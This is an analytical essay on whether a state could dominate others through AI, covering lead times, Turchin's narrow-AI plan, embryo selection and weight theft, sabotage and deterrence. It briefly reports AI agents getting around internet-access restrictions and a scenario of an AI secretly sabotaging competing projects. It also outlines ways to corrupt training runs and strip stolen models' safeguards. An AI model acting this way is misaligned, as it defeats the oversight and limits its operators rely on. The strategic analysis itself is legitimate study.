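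AI can speed up design more easily than later stages such as production. Suppose a country leads its rival by 6.5 months, which is the Institute for Progress's estimate of the American lead over China, and AI makes its research ten times faster but its factories only twice as fast. During those months it gains more than five years' worth of designs but only 13 months' worth of production. It could have plans for a fleet of submarine-hunting drones but have built hardly any of them.

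Testing and training add further delays. A new interceptor has to hit real targets, and crews have to practise with it. Robots can replace some of the crews, but someone has to build and test the robots too. Simulations can shorten this work, but they cannot reveal a rival's countermeasures that nobody in the leading state has imagined.

The defender faces the same problem. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that construction of the first American Columbia-class missile submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031. If AI made such submarines detectable next year, the leader's rival could not replace its own quickly and would have to rely at first on cheap measures such as decoys, new patrol routes and a higher state of alert. The slow pace of construction protects the weaker side if these measures are enough, but helps the leader if only new submarines would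 do.

### How long the lead would have to last

A state needs a very large lead in capability to dominate others quickly by military means, but the lead only has to last until it has built and used the necessary forces. Pimpale expects AI to make building these forces affordable by the mid-2030s, which leaves a rival time to respond unless progress speeds up sharply. A programme that would ordinarily take ten years would have to go more than 18 times faster to fit into a 6.5-month lead. It would also have to stay ahead of the rival's countermeasures, and thousands of new satellites would be hard to hide. The state's leaders would also have to be willing to use their advantage before it fades, which US leaders were not during their country's nuclear monopoly.

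Outgrowing all other countries economically is a less daring strategy, but it takes much longer. Suppose a country produces a quarter of the world's output and all other countries together grow by 3% a year.

| The leading country's annual growth | Time until it produces as much as all others combined | Time until it produces 99% of world output |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17 years | 87 years |
| 30% | 5 years | 24 years |
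| 100% | 1.7 years | 9 years |

These figures assume that other countries never match the leader's growth. If they start doubling their output every year only four months after the leader does, the leader's size relative to them increases by about a quarter and then stops increasing. The leader could keep increasing its relative size if growth kept getting faster, or if it prevented the others from getting the technology. Otherwise, a lead of a few months is far too short for one country to outgrow the rest of the world.

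## The route through specialised AI in state hands

A state might be able to dominate others without building the most capable general model, by combining many narrow AI systems with the weapons and intelligence services it already has. Turchin argues in *Narrow AI Nanny* (2018) that a nuclear superpower could gain a decisive strategic advantage this way, and that this is most likely to happen in the American NSA or the Chinese government.

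Turchin is interested in such an advantage because he assumes that nobody can make a self-improving superintelligence safe, so somebody has to stop everyone else from building one. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel had proposed an "AI Nanny" for this job, a system somewhat more intelligent than people that would watch over the whole planet. According to *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* (Turchin, Denkenberger and Green, 2019), critics replied that making the Nanny safe would mean solving nearly all the problems of making a superintelligence safe. Turchin therefore asks whether narrow AI could do the job instead.

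### Why an intelligence agency

Turchin's first premise is that a superpower already has most of what it needs. It has nuclear weapons, sensor networks, huge data collections, large computers and plenty of money. The same AI is therefore worth more to a superpower than to a company. For example, a program that recognises missile launchers in satellite images is of little use to a company without missiles.

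His second premise is that an agency will always be ahead of public knowledge, as agencies have been in cryptography, because it can read everything that outside researchers publish without publishing anything itself. However, a rival's agency can read the same papers, so any lead one agency has over the other must come from its own secret work and from how well it uses what it knows.

The third premise is that a state can combine several narrow systems. Turchin doubts that any one of them would be enough, and thinks only a very large, well-coordinated project could guarantee dominance. In 2018 he thought only the United States and China had the resources and determination for such a project.

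As evidence that intelligence agencies are interested in AI, Turchin cites reports that the NSA had about 40,000 employees and a budget of around $10 billion, and that the CIA was running 137 AI projects. He also cites a reported NSA system called MonsterMind, which would block foreign cyberattacks automatically and could perhaps strike back. These reports do not show that the agencies were ahead of anyone. Turchin thinks it is useless to search public sources for the most serious projects because they would be secret, which makes this part of his argument almost impossible to test.

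### Five kinds of system

Most of the systems Turchin describes belong to one of five kinds, and each has an obvious difficulty.

| Kind of system | What it would do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Data-driven surveillance | Find patterns and hidden connections in very large collections of data | The state first has to get the data |
| Code-breaking | Read a rival's secret messages | The rival can change its ciphers |
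| Strategic planning | Search for winning moves, as programs do in the board game Go | The program needs an accurate model of the world |
| Engineering | Design better or cheaper weapons | The state still has to build and test them |
| Group reasoning | Help teams share knowledge, search for information and make forecasts | People still have to agree and act |

The first two kinds could together produce what Turchin calls informational dominance, in which a rival has no secrets and the leading state keeps all of its own. The leading state might then be able to disarm its rival, or just threaten to, and make it accept inspections without a war.

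### What code-breaking achieved in the Second World War

Turchin's best precedent is the Allied effort against Enigma, a cipher machine that the German armed forces used. British codebreakers at Bletchley Park used electromechanical machines called bombes to test possible Enigma settings. A bombe was far better than people at this one task and useless for others, though it was not AI in the modern sense. The British used the codename Ultra for the intelligence they got from Enigma and other important enemy ciphers.

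According to *The influence of ULTRA in the Second World War* (Hinsley, 1992), a lecture by a historian who had worked at Bletchley Park, Bletchley's clearest success came in the Atlantic in 1941. From June of that year, it could read German naval messages quickly enough for convoys to avoid the U-boats. U-boats sank an average of 282,000 tons of shipping a month in the four months to the end of June, but only 120,000 tons a month for the rest of the year. The reduction saved about 350 ships.

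On land, knowing the enemy's plans was often not enough to win. In May 1941 the British had full details of the German attack on Crete and still lost the island, though they inflicted heavy losses on the Germans. Hinsley thinks Ultra contributed less to the victory at Alamein in 1942 than the British army's superiority of about five to one in tanks and aircraft.

Even very good intelligence had gaps. Before the Normandy landings, the Allies had identified and located 58 German divisions with only two mistakes that later mattered. One was not knowing exactly where the 21st Panzer Division was, which Hinsley considers the decisive reason the Allies failed to take Caen in the first two days.

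The British Academy's *Hinsley, Francis Harry, 1918-1998* records Hinsley's view that Ultra shortened the war by at least one year and perhaps two. He thinks the Normandy landings might have had to wait until 1946 without it. But he rejects the claim that Ultra won the war by itself. Britain had survived until June 1941 with little help from it, and by the end of that year the Soviet Union and the United States were fighting on Britain's side.

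The Enigma case therefore supports Turchin's premise that a narrow system can greatly strengthen a state that already has armies and fleets, but not the conclusion that such a state could then dominate others. Ultra helped a powerful coalition defeat Germany sooner, but the war lasted four years after Ultra began to make a difference.

### What Stuxnet achieved

Turchin also mentions Stuxnet, a computer worm that researchers discovered in 2010 and that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel. It changed the speed of centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz while showing the operators normal readings. Outside experts estimated that it destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges, roughly a tenth of those at the plant.

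Stuxnet shows that a state can secretly sabotage another state's most closely guarded equipment, but the sabotage only delayed Iran's programme and gave nobody control over the Iranian government. Turchin overstates its effect by calling it an example of using cyberweapons to disarm an enemy. Iran had no nuclear weapons to lose, and it replaced the centrifuges and continued to enrich uranium. The worm also spread to computers outside the plant, where security companies could study it and warn others about the flaws it exploited.

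### How a state would know that its advantage is decisive

A government can measure its own abilities fairly well, but whether they are decisive also depends on what its rivals are hiding. It may start a world war it cannot win if it overestimates its advantage, or never use that advantage if it underestimates it. Rivals can encourage this uncertainty, as in Turchin's example of the Soviet claim in 1947, two years before the first Soviet test, that the secret of the atomic bomb was no longer a secret.

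This is why he thinks dominance in information has to come first. Suppose a government believes there is a 20% chance that its rival has a hidden countermeasure. If its spies would discover such a countermeasure half the time, finding nothing only lowers the chance to 11%. If they would discover it 95% of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 1%. So a government with excellent surveillance can learn much more from finding nothing.

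Turchin thinks narrow AI makes it unusually easy to know that one is ahead. He argues that the people who built the bombes probably knew they were better at code-breaking than the Axis, because the Germans would have switched to harder codes if they had been able to do the same.

The history of the war at sea is less reassuring. The Germans did switch to a harder code for their U-boats in February 1942, and Bletchley could not regularly read U-boat messages again until December, according to the Naval Historical Review. U-boats sank more than 100 ships a month that summer. Meanwhile, German codebreakers were reading the cipher that the Allies used for transatlantic convoys, and by December 1942 they could read 80% of the messages sent in it, the Review reports.

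The Allies suspected that the Germans had broken the cipher but did not establish it until May 1943, according to *Compromise of Allied Codes and Ciphers by German Naval Communication Intelligence*. They introduced a new cipher the following month. Turchin is partly right about the comparison, since German naval codebreakers concentrated on simpler codes and largely neglected the most secure machine ciphers, according to the NSA's declassified study *Wartime Achievement on Major British Systems* (2013). But the Allies could be better at code-breaking overall and still fail to notice that the enemy was reading their messages. A state that believes it has informational dominance could be making the same mistake.

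A state may also lose its advantage by revealing it. Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* distinguishes public capabilities, which a state can reveal and still use, from covert ones, which stop working once rivals know about them. Code-breaking is a covert capability. The British kept Ultra secret until the 1970s, and if they had used it to threaten Germany during the war, the Germans would have changed their ciphers. Informational dominance is therefore better suited to a surprise attack than to the almost peaceful takeover that Turchin has in mind.

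Turchin also concedes that any decisive advantage from narrow AI would be temporary and might last no more than a year. He does not calculate this figure, but he expects fierce competition and thinks general AI would soon follow. In that year the state would have to combine its systems, check that its advantage was real, persuade its leaders to act and then prevent everyone else from catching up. Pimpale argues that a state in this position has a strong incentive to use the first opportunity that looks good enough, because waiting lets competitors catch up. Checking takes time, so a shorter advantage makes a government more likely to act before confirming it.

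### Global policing as the end state

A one-year advantage can lead to permanent domination only if the state uses it to prevent rivals from recovering. In Turchin's plan, the state first gains an advantage it knows is decisive, then takes over the world. Next, it creates a worldwide surveillance system, which he calls AI Police, to control nuclear weapons, biological risks and unauthorised AI research. Finally, it bans advanced AI research or allows it to proceed slowly by some safe path.

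The AI Police would have to find and monitor every laboratory and researcher capable of building dangerous AI. Turchin compares this to predictive policing in New Orleans, where software from Palantir analysed people's social connections to pick out potential criminals for closer monitoring. He thinks the AI Police would do the same work as today's intelligence agencies, but without blind spots. A state that had won through surveillance could use the same systems for this policing, but one that had won with a program for planning nuclear war would quickly have to invent a new system for it.

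A government that only wanted to prevent dangerous AI might not need to watch everybody. Turchin and colleagues point out that AI depends on scarce goods, and that the scarcest are chip factories. They counted about 200 in 2019. Inspecting factories and large data centres would be much less intrusive than monitoring every researcher. Inspections might not be enough, though, because people could build dangerous AI with existing chips, and the inspectors would still need authority in every country.

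Turchin worries that centralised surveillance tends not to cover the people who run it, so those in charge of the AI Police could watch everyone else without being watched themselves. He suggests that a decentralised system, or transparency that applies to everyone, might avoid this, but does not explain how either would work. He also warns that corrupt officials could use a government's AI for their own profit, and that a world government might become totalitarian. Either would turn a state's domination of the world into rule by a few people.

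He calls his plan "dangerous but realistic" and says that it is "not what we recommend". He would much prefer countries to set up a United Nations committee to prevent global risks, but thinks this is unlikely without a shock such as a dangerous pandemic. His position is not entirely consistent, because he concludes that an advantage from narrow AI may still be the only chance to prevent a hostile superintelligence.

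### Whether narrow AI could be enough

One objection is that narrow AI gives a state only a major strategic advantage, not a decisive one. Turchin largely accepts this. He interprets Sotala as saying that a decisive advantage requires superintelligence, and he admits that most of the methods he describes would give only a major one. He adds that the smaller the advantage, the riskier and more violent it would be to use.

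Sotala's *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* defines an advantage by what it can achieve, not by the kind of AI that produces it, so its definitions do not rule out a decisive advantage from narrower abilities. In one of its scenarios, Google follows the advice of an AI that is especially good at strategy and becomes the dominant world power, partly because the AI secretly sabotages competing projects. Sotala also argues that abilities that could lead to catastrophe might appear at any stage between narrow AI and superintelligence.

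The same narrow AI could also give a state a decisive advantage over countries without nuclear weapons, but only a major advantage over the world as a whole.

Another objection is that nobody can model the world well enough to plan a takeover. Turchin hopes that a program might treat nuclear strategy as a game like Go, so that the country with the better program would win. Unlike Go players, however, governments hide their forces and change the rules by inventing new weapons. A program can also practise Go by playing millions of games, but governments cannot practise a nuclear war. Turchin himself thinks a perfect model is unlikely without AGI.

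A state can benefit from an imperfect model as long as it is better than its rivals' models. Such a model could be enough for a trade negotiation, but an attack on a nuclear power leaves almost no room for error.

A third objection is that intelligence agencies may be behind private labs. Turchin describes a superpower's money for secret AI as almost unlimited compared with companies' budgets. Yet the NSA budget he cites, which paid for everything the agency did, was less than a tenth of private American investment in AI in 2024. The agency's lead in cryptography also came partly from employing many mathematicians, while the best AI models require enormous numbers of chips and engineers who know how to use them. A government could hide a small team of codebreakers much more easily than a data centre that uses as much electricity as a city.

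### The argument in 2026

Turchin wrote when narrow AI was advancing quickly and general AI lagged behind. Since then, general models have learned to do much of what he expected from specialised systems, including writing software, finding security flaws and searching through large collections of documents. Private companies built these models, and governments buy access to them. Even the NSA has reportedly used one of these models, Claude Mythos, for hacking. That is one of the fields where Turchin would most have expected an agency to have better tools of its own.

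This weakens his premise about secrecy. A company that sells a model to an agency knows roughly what the model can do, and so do its other customers. A rival state may have a similar model within months. The agency could still keep secret how it uses the model and what data it adds. It may also have trouble keeping its supplier, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed. In 2019, Turchin and colleagues suggested one way around this: a superpower might seize the archives and work of a large private company. An American president would face serious legal obstacles to doing so.

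His premise about existing assets has held up better. When an agency connects a general model to intercepted messages, satellite images and military networks, it gets a specialised system that no company could build alone. This may take less time and money than developing a separate narrow AI for every task.

Relying on general models also makes a broad technology programme easier to steal. If fifty specialised systems all run on the same model, a thief who copies its weights gets a large part of each system, though not the secret data or the weapons. A flaw in the model may also affect all fifty. A state could protect itself by using several models from different companies, but then it would depend on more suppliers.

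The order in which AI has gained its abilities may be the biggest problem for Turchin's plan. One condition he lists for gaining a decisive advantage without self-improving AI, taken from the writer Alex Mennen, is that AI becomes better at taking over the world than at programming AI. So far, AI has been especially good at programming. Claude already leads about a quarter of Anthropic's own AI research and development, according to the company's index, while nobody has shown that an AI can reliably plan a war. If this continues, a state that gained an advantage from specialised AI might have very little time to use it before another project automated its own research and overtook the state.

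## The route through human cognitive enhancement

In a state's technology programme, people still choose most of the questions, judge the results and decide what to build next. If the state could make those people more able, the rest of the programme might go faster, from weapons design to AI research. *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014) calls human capital a major input to scientific progress. Enhancement also needs few advanced chips, so export controls on them would do little to stop it.

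The main means of enhancing human cognition are embryo selection, drugs, brain-computer interfaces and better tools for group reasoning. Existing drugs can work within hours, but embryo selection takes about 25 years to produce a researcher.

### Embryo selection

In IVF, doctors fertilise eggs outside the body and then transfer an embryo to the womb. They can first take a few cells from each embryo and read its DNA. A polygenic score adds up the small effects of thousands of genetic variants to predict a trait such as IQ, which has an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. If parents use the embryo with the highest score, the average gain over a random embryo is:

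expected gain = expected maximum of n normal draws × standard deviation of predicted ability among the embryos

Shulman and Bostrom assumed a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points among embryos, according to *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blogger's summary of their paper. In a normal distribution, the highest of ten random draws averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of a hundred averages 2.51. Choosing the highest-scoring embryo from ten would therefore add about 11.5 points on average, and choosing it from a hundred would add about 18.8.

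Only about half of a population's genetic variation occurs between siblings, so a standard deviation of 7.5 points among sibling embryos requires a score that predicts about 50% of the variation in IQ across the population. Nobody has a score that good. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, an essay by a critic, uses 14%, an estimate from sibling data of the most such a score could predict. At 14%, the standard deviation falls to about 4 points and the gain from selecting among ten embryos falls to about 6.

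The scores available in 2019 did much worse. *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (2019), by Karavani and colleagues, put the average gain at about 2.5 IQ points, with wide uncertainty for any one child. The Genetic Literacy Project reports the study's result for ten embryos as about 3 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 2 points.

| Embryos to choose from | Gain if the standard deviation is 7.5 | Gain if it is 4 | Gain if it is 2 |
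|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.7 points | 4.7 points | 2.3 points |
| 10 | 11.5 points | 6.2 points | 3.1 points |
| 100 | 18.8 points | 10.0 points | 5.0 points |

Scores have since improved. A newer commercial score predicts about 20% of the variation in general ability, according to its developers, after correcting for the unreliability of short tests. By the same formula, using it to select among ten embryos would add about 7 IQ points, or about 6 without the correction. The developers keep their method secret, so outsiders cannot verify the score's accuracy. For comparison, one person's results on two IQ tests taken a month apart differ by 8 points on average, according to the critic's essay.

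Real clinics would achieve less than the formula suggests. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a cost-benefit analysis based on the science of 2016 and 2017, reports that a typical IVF patient has about five embryos, and the best one may not survive freezing or implant. With the best score available in 2016, the formula predicted a gain of about 3 points from ten embryos. After allowing for these losses in two groups of real patients, the analysis found gains of only 0.39 and 0.68 points.

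Even under the optimistic assumption, embryo selection would add few researchers. Suppose parents choose the best of ten embryos, with a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points. About one person in 740 has an IQ above 145, and the share among these parents' children would be roughly five times as high. But if only 1% of births used the method, the country would have 4 or 5% more such people, and not all of them would become researchers. A government could probably get the same increase much sooner by recruiting abroad.

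An embryo that parents choose in 2026 could become a trained researcher in about 2052. Shulman and Bostrom expected embryo selection on its own to have significant but probably not drastic effects over the next 50 years.

### Repeated selection in the laboratory

Shulman and Bostrom thought a related technique, iterated embryo selection, could have much larger effects. Scientists would choose the best embryos, turn their stem cells into sperm and eggs, combine these to make new embryos, and repeat. If the sperm and eggs matured in six months or less, five rounds might take two and a half years, while five ordinary human generations would take more than a century. At 11.5 IQ points a round, five rounds would add almost 60 points, though the gain would be smaller if each round left less genetic variation for the next.

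According to the EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection*, the main technical obstacle is deriving sperm and eggs from embryonic stem cells. The cost-benefit analysis suggested that the technique was more than ten years away and might cost $1 million to $100 million. A state could easily afford that and spread the cost over many children. But the children would be less closely related to the parents who raised them, and scientists would have to start with many donors or devote some of the selection to avoiding the effects of inbreeding. Nobody knows how healthy people so far outside the normal range would be. If the technique worked by 2036, the first researchers born through it would start work in the 2060s.

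### Brain-computer interfaces

A brain-computer interface lets a brain and a computer communicate directly, through electrodes on the scalp or inside the skull. Doctors developed interfaces for patients with conditions such as paralysis. A state might want interfaces for healthy people, so that its researchers could work with computers faster or stay alert for longer.

China announced the goal of merging human and machine intelligence in its 2017 national AI plan, according to *Bibliometric Analysis of China's Non-Therapeutic Brain-Computer Interface Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Some Chinese scientists mean this literally, and others use it as a metaphor for people and machines depending on each other. CSET's *Key Takeaways* from the study describe cognitive augmentation as a primary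 goal of Chinese brain-computer interface researchers and their funders.

The Chinese state has committed money and staff to this aim. Jamestown Foundation's *Brain-Computer Interfaces* reports that these interfaces are among seven cutting-edge technologies in China's 14th five-year plan. *Brain-Computer Interface Systems, Qiyuan Lab, and the PRC's AI Push* reports that a Beijing AI laboratory led by a major general of the People's Liberation Army has hired more people for interface research since 2023. Hannas told The Washington Times (2025) that 30 to 40% of the Chinese government's spending on AGI may go to alternatives to large language models. That rough estimate also covers AI that imitates the brain, so it does not show how much China spends on enhancing people.

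Hannas and colleagues found 663 Chinese papers and 114 patents relevant to enhancement. Two experts counted work as relevant if it had "current or potential use" for going beyond the repair of lost functions, so the total measures interest in enhancement rather than success at it.

Most of the papers used electrodes on the scalp, which are cheap and safe but pick up a weak, blurred signal. Jennifer Wang, one of the two experts, compares this to listening to a concert through walls. She thinks typing Chinese characters by brain signal is still too slow to be practical for healthy people. Max Riesenhuber, a neuroscientist and the other expert, considers flying drones this way a gimmick at present, because ordinary hand controls work much better. Neither expert reports an interface that made healthy people reason better.

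Implants can record far more information and stimulate precise parts of the brain, but they require surgery. Riesenhuber thinks Chinese teams are highly likely to develop fast, minimally invasive implants in the near future. These might exchange data faster than a keyboard, but that would not necessarily make anyone a better researcher. A faster connection would save almost no time for a scientist who spends a week thinking about an experiment and a minute typing the result. Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that healthy people can already get most of the benefits of an implant by using a computer through their eyes and hands.

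Brain-computer interfaces may help a government monitor people before they help it do research. Riesenhuber thinks scalp recordings already carry enough information to monitor attention, fatigue and mood, and he lists deception among the states researchers are trying to detect. Hannas and colleagues mention political control as a possible use. If such monitoring became reliable, a small group could use it to check the loyalty of officials and officers, which would strengthen the few-hands premise more than the technical-lead premise.

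### Drugs and group reasoning

Stimulants such as caffeine and modafinil work within hours, and armed forces have given them to tired pilots. These drugs mostly restore alertness lost through lack of sleep. Studies of healthy, rested people have found small and inconsistent benefits. Many researchers already drink coffee, so a state would gain little by supplying more. A new drug would need years of trials, and scientists do not yet know how to raise general ability much with any drug.

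Tools for group reasoning could help within months. They include software that combines people's estimates, shows where they disagree and finds relevant work elsewhere in an organisation. Suppose 25 analysts estimate how many missiles a rival has, each with a typical error of 10 missiles. If their errors are independent, the typical error of their average is 10 divided by the square root of 25, or 2. But if their errors have a correlation of 0.3 because they have read the same reports, the typical error of the average is about 5.7, and adding more analysts cannot reduce it below about 5.5.

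Good tools have to give a group new information or different ways of thinking. AI systems may be the best source of both, since they can search documents and test an argument far faster than a colleague can. Some Chinese teams have also tested whether combining brain data from several people, or combining human and machine intelligence, solves complex problems more efficiently.

### The timeline beside AI progress

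The dates below are rough estimates that assume a state starts in 2026.

| Means | Earliest effect on research | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Existing drugs | The same day | Small gains, mostly in tired people |
| Group-reasoning tools | Within months | Gains depend on the task and are hard to separate from those of AI |
| Implanted interfaces | The 2030s | Help for patients, but no clear gain in healthy people's reasoning |
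| Embryo selection | About 2052 | Predicted gains of a few IQ points |
| Iterated embryo selection | The 2060s | None in people |

Evidence on embryo selection will also be slow to arrive. According to the cost-benefit analysis, the first baby from selection on several polygenic scores was born in mid-2020, so nobody can yet check how well the method predicts adult ability.

AI is moving much faster than human cognitive enhancement, as the jump in Claude's share of Anthropic's own research during 2026 shows. If progress continues at a similar pace, AI will probably do most research tasks before a child selected as an embryo this year finishes primary school. A programme combining AI with human enhancement would therefore get its early gains from AI and group-reasoning tools, and perhaps some from brain-computer interfaces in the 2030s. Genetic enhancement would arrive too late to help the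 state win a race that ends within 20 years.

### Consent, resistance and copying

An embryo cannot consent to enhancement, and a democratic government could hardly order couples to have IVF. It could pay for the treatment, but most people who do not need IVF would probably avoid it. Twenty-five years later, the children might not want to become scientists or work for the state. A government could more easily pressure its soldiers and employees to take drugs or accept implants, but it would risk losing its best researchers to employers who did not pressure them.

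Public support for embryo screening depends heavily on its purpose. In the American survey reported in *Public Attitudes, Interests, and Concerns Regarding Polygenic Embryo Screening*, 77 to 81% approved of screening embryos for cancer, heart disease or Alzheimer's disease. The EA Forum entry cites older surveys in which only 13 to 28% approved of selecting for intelligence. It compares these results with attitudes to IVF before the first IVF birth in 1978, which suggests that opinion could change once people see healthy children. For now, professional societies say that polygenic screening is not ready for clinical use, according to *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care*.

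Authoritarian governments face resistance too. Wang reports that Chinese schools tried headbands that measured pupils' concentration, but the trials stopped after a media backlash.

Rivals could copy most of these methods. A polygenic score is a list of genetic variants with a number for each, so a thief could copy it as easily as a model's weights. It would work less well for people of different ancestry, so a rival might still have to collect its own genetic data. Chemists can analyse a drug, and companies sell group-reasoning software to many customers. Implants depend more on the skills of surgeons and engineers, but they can move abroad. Charles Lieber, a former Harvard chemist whom an American court convicted of hiding his ties to a Chinese recruitment programme, now directs a state-backed brain-computer interface laboratory in Shenzhen, according to The Debrief's *Convicted Harvard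 Scientist Rebuilds Career in China Through Controversial Brain-Computer Interface Lab*.

Embryo selection also gives rivals an unusually long warning. If they notice a large programme five years after it starts, they have about 20 years before its first children become researchers. In that time they could start their own programmes, recruit more scientists or buy more chips.

### When enhancement could matter

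Enhancement could matter more if AI stalls before it can automate most research. Human ability would then continue to limit scientific progress, and a country that had used embryo selection widely for decades might gain an advantage in the second half of the century. It would still compete with countries that improved their schools or attracted more foreign scientists, and those measures would take effect sooner.

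A lasting international ban on advanced AI would have a similar effect. Inspectors would control chip factories and data centres but have no reason to close fertility clinics, so states could still compete through enhancement. But the ban would have to last at least a generation, because a state that secretly broke it after ten years could overtake one whose enhanced children were still in primary school.

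A government might have a different reason to pursue enhancement if AI proves uncontrollable. It might want more able people to work out how to make AI safe before anyone built a more powerful system. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New Paper* (2013) suggested that, apart from simulating whole brains on computers, iterated embryo selection might be the only way of raising human intelligence that could substantially change the odds of success this century. The institute was unsure whether it would improve those odds. Smarter people might be wiser about AI, but work on making AI more capable can be divided among many people, while work on making it safe may be harder to divide. A large new generation of brilliant researchers might therefore build a dangerous system before working out how to make it safe.

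## How rivals could copy, sabotage, attack or bargain

Besides improving its own research, a government that falls behind in AI can copy the leading project, sabotage or attack it, take more risks to overtake it, or negotiate limits on both sides. Any of these could end a technical lead before the leading state turns it into power, and some could start a war.

### Ways to copy a project

A rival that steals model weights gets a finished model. Its hackers might break into the computers that store the weights, or an employee of the leading project might copy them for the rival. With enough chips, the rival can then run the model, remove its safeguards and train it further. But the theft yields only one model, which goes out of date as the leading project trains the next.

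Stolen methods, such as training code, ways of preparing data and the results of failed experiments, take longer to become useful but also help the rival build later models. In their 2023 essay *The Key To Winning The Global AI Race*, Schneider and Mittelsteadt argue that programmers can learn directly from a stolen algorithm, whereas China has struggled to turn foreign aircraft blueprints into a commercial jet because precision manufacturing is hard to learn from documents.

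Recruiting researchers is usually legal. Schneider and Mittelsteadt wrote that Chinese companies could offer top researchers salaries in the millions, or hire them to work in the companies' laboratories near San Francisco. Anthropic's Dario Amodei began his AI career at one of these laboratories.

A rival can distill the leader's model without breaking in, by sending it a very large number of questions and training its own model on the answers. The Institute for Progress estimates that distillation has already halved the American lead over China. A project could prevent it by letting no outsiders use its best model, but it would lose the revenue from selling access.

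### How well labs protect their models

The RAND Corporation's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024) defines five security levels, each by the strongest attackers a lab can probably stop.

| Level | Attackers the lab can probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy opportunities |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and insiders |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by the most capable state agencies |
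| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable state agencies |

A project that hopes to dominate other states needs level 5 security, because a rival that fears for its independence will make stealing the weights a top priority. Amodei conceded in 2023 that if a state made stealing Anthropic's weights a top priority, "they would succeed" (quoted in Schneider and Mittelsteadt).

The bleakest public assessment since then is *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), which draws on a year of interviews with more than 100 people, including lab researchers, intelligence professionals and former state hackers. It concludes that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American lab. In an earlier investigation, insiders had told Harris and Harris that foreign states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. One researcher mentioned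 a running joke that his lab was "the leading Chinese AI lab" because of all the spying.

Harris and Harris's evidence is hard to check because most of their interviewees are anonymous and some passages are blacked out. They also have a reason to stress the danger, since they want the government to secure AI research. They acknowledge that most labs had improved their security somewhat since 2024. But OpenAI's agents twice got around restrictions on their internet access in 2026, which suggests that leading labs still make mistakes a foreign agency could exploit.

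Harris and Harris describe a weakness in the supply chain that better passwords and locks would not fix. American data centres rely on important components from Chinese factories, and China could alter these components to spy on a project or disable it. Factories in Taiwan make and package most of the chips. Moving this production to the United States would take years, so a project that started now would have to use parts it could not fully trust.

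The other problem is insiders. Many researchers in American labs are Chinese nationals, and China's government is known to pressure people, including American citizens, through relatives or money. A government could remove everyone with such ties, but it would lose many of its best researchers.

For this reason, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, reject trying to keep secrets from another superpower. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They expect that such security would take years of extreme effort and drive away foreign researchers. They would instead protect models well enough to keep the weights from terrorists and to stop employees from publishing them for ideological reasons. This level of security may be sensible for a country that can accept capable rivals,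 but it gives up the secrecy that a bid for dominance requires.

### What one theft does to a lead

Suppose the leading project has a 6.5-month lead and a rival steals its newest model on the day training ends. The leader's only remaining advantage is its extra chips. If it has seven times as much compute as the rival, roughly the ratio of American to Chinese compute, it can run about seven times as many copies of the model.

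A project whose model is stolen can regain its lead. If the model automates AI research, the leader might progress at ten times the old pace and the rival, with fewer chips, at five times. Four months after the theft, the leader would be ahead by what used to be 20 months of progress, and the rival would need another four months to catch up to that point. A single theft therefore matters most if it happens shortly before the leader would have used its lead. A spy who keeps access to the project can repeat the theft whenever the gap becomes dangerous.

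Harris and Harris describe a worse sequence, which national security professionals told them was a real possibility. In it, China watches an American lab until the lab is close to building superintelligence, steals what it needs, quietly sabotages the lab's remaining work and has Chinese companies finish building it. In the example above, two months of successful sabotage would put the rival ahead by the equivalent of 10 months of progress at the old pace.

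Strict security could prevent theft but make an attack more likely. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a rival will keep pace with the project if it can steal the project's work, but may decide to attack if it cannot. They add that extreme security tends to concentrate a project in a few places, where one attack would do more damage.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states will deter each other from bidding for AI dominance by threatening to disable any project that attempts it. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Their reasoning has four steps:

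1. If a state builds superintelligence and controls it, other states are at its mercy. If the state loses control, everyone is in danger. Its rivals have reason to stop the project in both cases.
2. The rivals can find the project and damage it fairly easily.
3. Every government knows this, so it expects its rivals to disable a project that comes too close to superintelligence.
4. No government therefore tries to build one alone.

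Rivals would begin by spying. Next they might secretly corrupt the training data, change the weights or make the chips fail more often. The lab might blame bad luck, because training runs are unpredictable even without interference. If secret methods were not enough, rivals could openly attack a data centre's cooling system or power supply with malware, then fire missiles at it, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think the missiles would probably be unnecessary.

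They also doubt that a project could protect itself by building its data centre underground. A buried data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and could cost several hundred billion dollars in total, and adding chips later would be very difficult. Spies and hackers could still get in, and rivals could sabotage the site during construction.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect that this balance would take work to maintain. They want governments to tell each other which actions would provoke which response, build large data centres far from cities, and allow inspections so that nobody attacks a site that only serves ordinary customers. They also suggest an understanding not to fortify data centres, similar to the 1972 treaty that limited American and Soviet missile defences. They hope that countries would eventually develop superintelligence slowly and under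 joint supervision.

### Whether the threat would work

To deter a project, a rival has to see what it is doing. Satellites can find a large data centre but cannot show whether its chips are being used to answer customers' questions or to design the next model. Hendrycks and colleagues think that one unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on most AI companies. That may be true of companies, but a government project with tighter security would be a harder target. Barnett and Scher consider mutual deterrence stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and can sabotage it. Security against theft therefore also makes deterrence less reliable.

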